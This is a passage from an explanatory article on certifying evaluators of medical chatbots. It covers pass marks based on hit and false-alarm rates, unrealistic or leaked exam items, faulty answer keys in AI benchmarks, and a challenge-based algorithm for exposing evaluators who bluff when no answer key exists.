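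A pass mark for evaluators could be based on a decision that relies on their reports. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot has a serious failure, and will use it only if a clean report brings the risk below 15%. An evaluator who raises no false alarms would need to find at least 82% of such failures. The certifying body could then check whether people who reached that rate in the examination also reached it at work. Hospitals that accept different risks need different pass marks, so a certificate that gives the evaluator's rates of missed failures and false alarms would be more useful than one that shows only a pass.

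Another weakness is that people who passed the first version of CT-AI can keep their certificates without a retake. ISTQB added that version to its exam rules in August 2021, so some certificate holders may have qualified before ChatGPT existed.

### Unrealistic items, leaks and faulty keys

An examination with better pass marks could still mislead if the failures in it didn't resemble natural ones. For example, a pharmacist who plants a failure may multiply a dose by ten, while a real chatbot may give a reasonable dose for the wrong kind of patient. Using only natural failures wouldn't fully solve this, because the ones people have already found tend to be easier to spot, as OpenAI's experiment with programmers showed.

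Including both planted and natural failures at least lets the examiner compare how well the candidate finds each kind. Suppose half of the 40 faulty answers had planted failures and half had natural ones, and the candidate found 18 of the first 20 but only 12 of the second. The hit rate would be 75% overall, but 90% for planted failures and 60% for natural ones. For a chatbot whose failures were mostly natural, the 60% rate would be the better guide, and the report of 310 faulty answers in 1,000 would imply about 275 failures instead of the 200 implied by the overall rate. *Noisy but Valid* suggests estimating error rates separately for different kinds of response, though each estimate then depends on fewer items.

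An examination becomes less informative with each use as its items leak. An evaluator with a true hit rate of 60% who had seen ten of the 40 failures in advance would find 28 on average, enough to reach the pass mark in the earlier example. OffSec forbids candidates to discuss the content of its exams, but a ban is hard to enforce. For another of its certificates, OffSec assigns each candidate an exam at random from a pool. A certifying body could also compare scores on new and old items, and should retire the old ones if candidates suddenly did much better on them.

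New items can be harder or easier than earlier ones. According to *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, readers detected an average of 82%, 86% and 93% of cancers in three rounds of the test. A reader who scored 88% would have been above average in the first round and below average in the third. If the sets differed in difficulty, a fixed pass mark would have been harder to reach in one round than in another.

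Examiners of AI evaluators would have to replace old chatbot answers as models changed, so they would constantly need to check whether the new items were harder than the old ones. They could do this by reusing a few secret items from one year to the next. If candidates did as well as the previous year's on the repeated items but worse on the rest, the new items would probably be harder. Old items can't show whether people are good at evaluating new models, though, so they should make up only a small part of the examination.

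Answer keys can also be wrong, even when experts have spent a long time on them. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems used to test AI. In June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming tasks that people had already checked for quality. OpenAI audited 138 of them and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the share in the whole collection may well be lower, but the errors it found affect about 16% of all 500 tasks.

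Mistakes like these can harm good candidates most. Suppose that 5 of the 60 supposedly sound answers contained failures, and that the candidate from the first example reported all five. Under the key, these would be false alarms. After correction, the candidate would have 35 hits out of 45 and 7 false alarms out of 55, and *d*′ would rise from 1.52 to 1.90. Examiners should therefore let candidates explain their answers and appeal their marks, and should recheck first the items that the best candidates most often get "wrong".

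### When nobody has an answer key

Sometimes there are no known answers. For example, a hospital may want someone to evaluate a chatbot in a language for which nobody has collected checked examples. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) offers a partial solution called the No-Data Algorithm. It borrows from cryptographic methods that let people prove they know a secret by responding to challenges.

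The algorithm needs a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine whether an answer is acceptable. For a medical chatbot, these might include whether the dose is within the safe range and whether the answer warns about interactions. The evaluator claims to know how the criteria combine into a verdict. A verifier, which may be a person or a program, tests that claim without knowing the right verdict:

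1. The evaluator gives a verdict on a chatbot answer and writes a new, similar answer that should get the same verdict.
2. Once the evaluator has committed to the new answer, the verifier chooses one of two checks at random.
3. One check looks at the parts. For each part of the original that bears on a criterion, the new answer must have a counterpart that meets or fails that criterion in the same way.
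4. The other check looks at the results. The new answer must get the same list of yeses and noes from the rubric as the original.
5. If the evaluator fails the check, the test of that answer ends. Otherwise it continues for a set number of rounds.

For example, an evaluator who says that an answer about ibuprofen fails because it leaves out a bleeding warning might write an answer about aspirin with the same omission. A bluffer might prepare an answer that would pass one check but not both, and can't predict which check is coming. De Wynter calculates that a bluffer has a one-in-four chance of passing each round, and so a (1/4)<sup>*r*</sup> chance of passing *r* rounds, which is about 1.6% for three rounds.

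De Wynter tried this on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and very little labelled data. Four native speakers labelled the answers so that he could check the results. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, served as both evaluator and verifier. It passed the challenges for 86% to 88% of the answers with the right rubric, but for only about 1% with a different rubric that it only claimed to know. A smaller model that was poor at West Frisian passed for about 35%, even with the right rubric.

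The algorithm is therefore good at exposing an evaluator who claims knowledge they don't have, but an evaluator can pass the challenges and still give inaccurate verdicts. In a simpler experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a basic program passed every challenge on the task it had learned, though only 62% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers' labels on about 76% of the West Frisian answers. A hospital could use the algorithm to reject an evaluator who is bluffing, but not to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate it needs to interpret a report.

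The result also depends on the rubric. If the hospital's rubric doesn't mention drug interactions, an evaluator who knows nothing about them can pass every challenge. De Wynter tested only machine evaluators, and the procedure would be slow for people. Three rounds on each of 40 answers would require up to 120 new answers, which would take ten hours to write at five minutes each.

Capture–recapture gives another estimate without an answer key, based on how much two evaluators' findings overlap, but someone still has to confirm that the findings are real. In many cases the hospital would do better to build a small key. A few native speakers and a pharmacist could agree on 100 answers in a week or two. The evaluator's score on those answers would be rough, but it would at least measure how many failures the evaluator finds.
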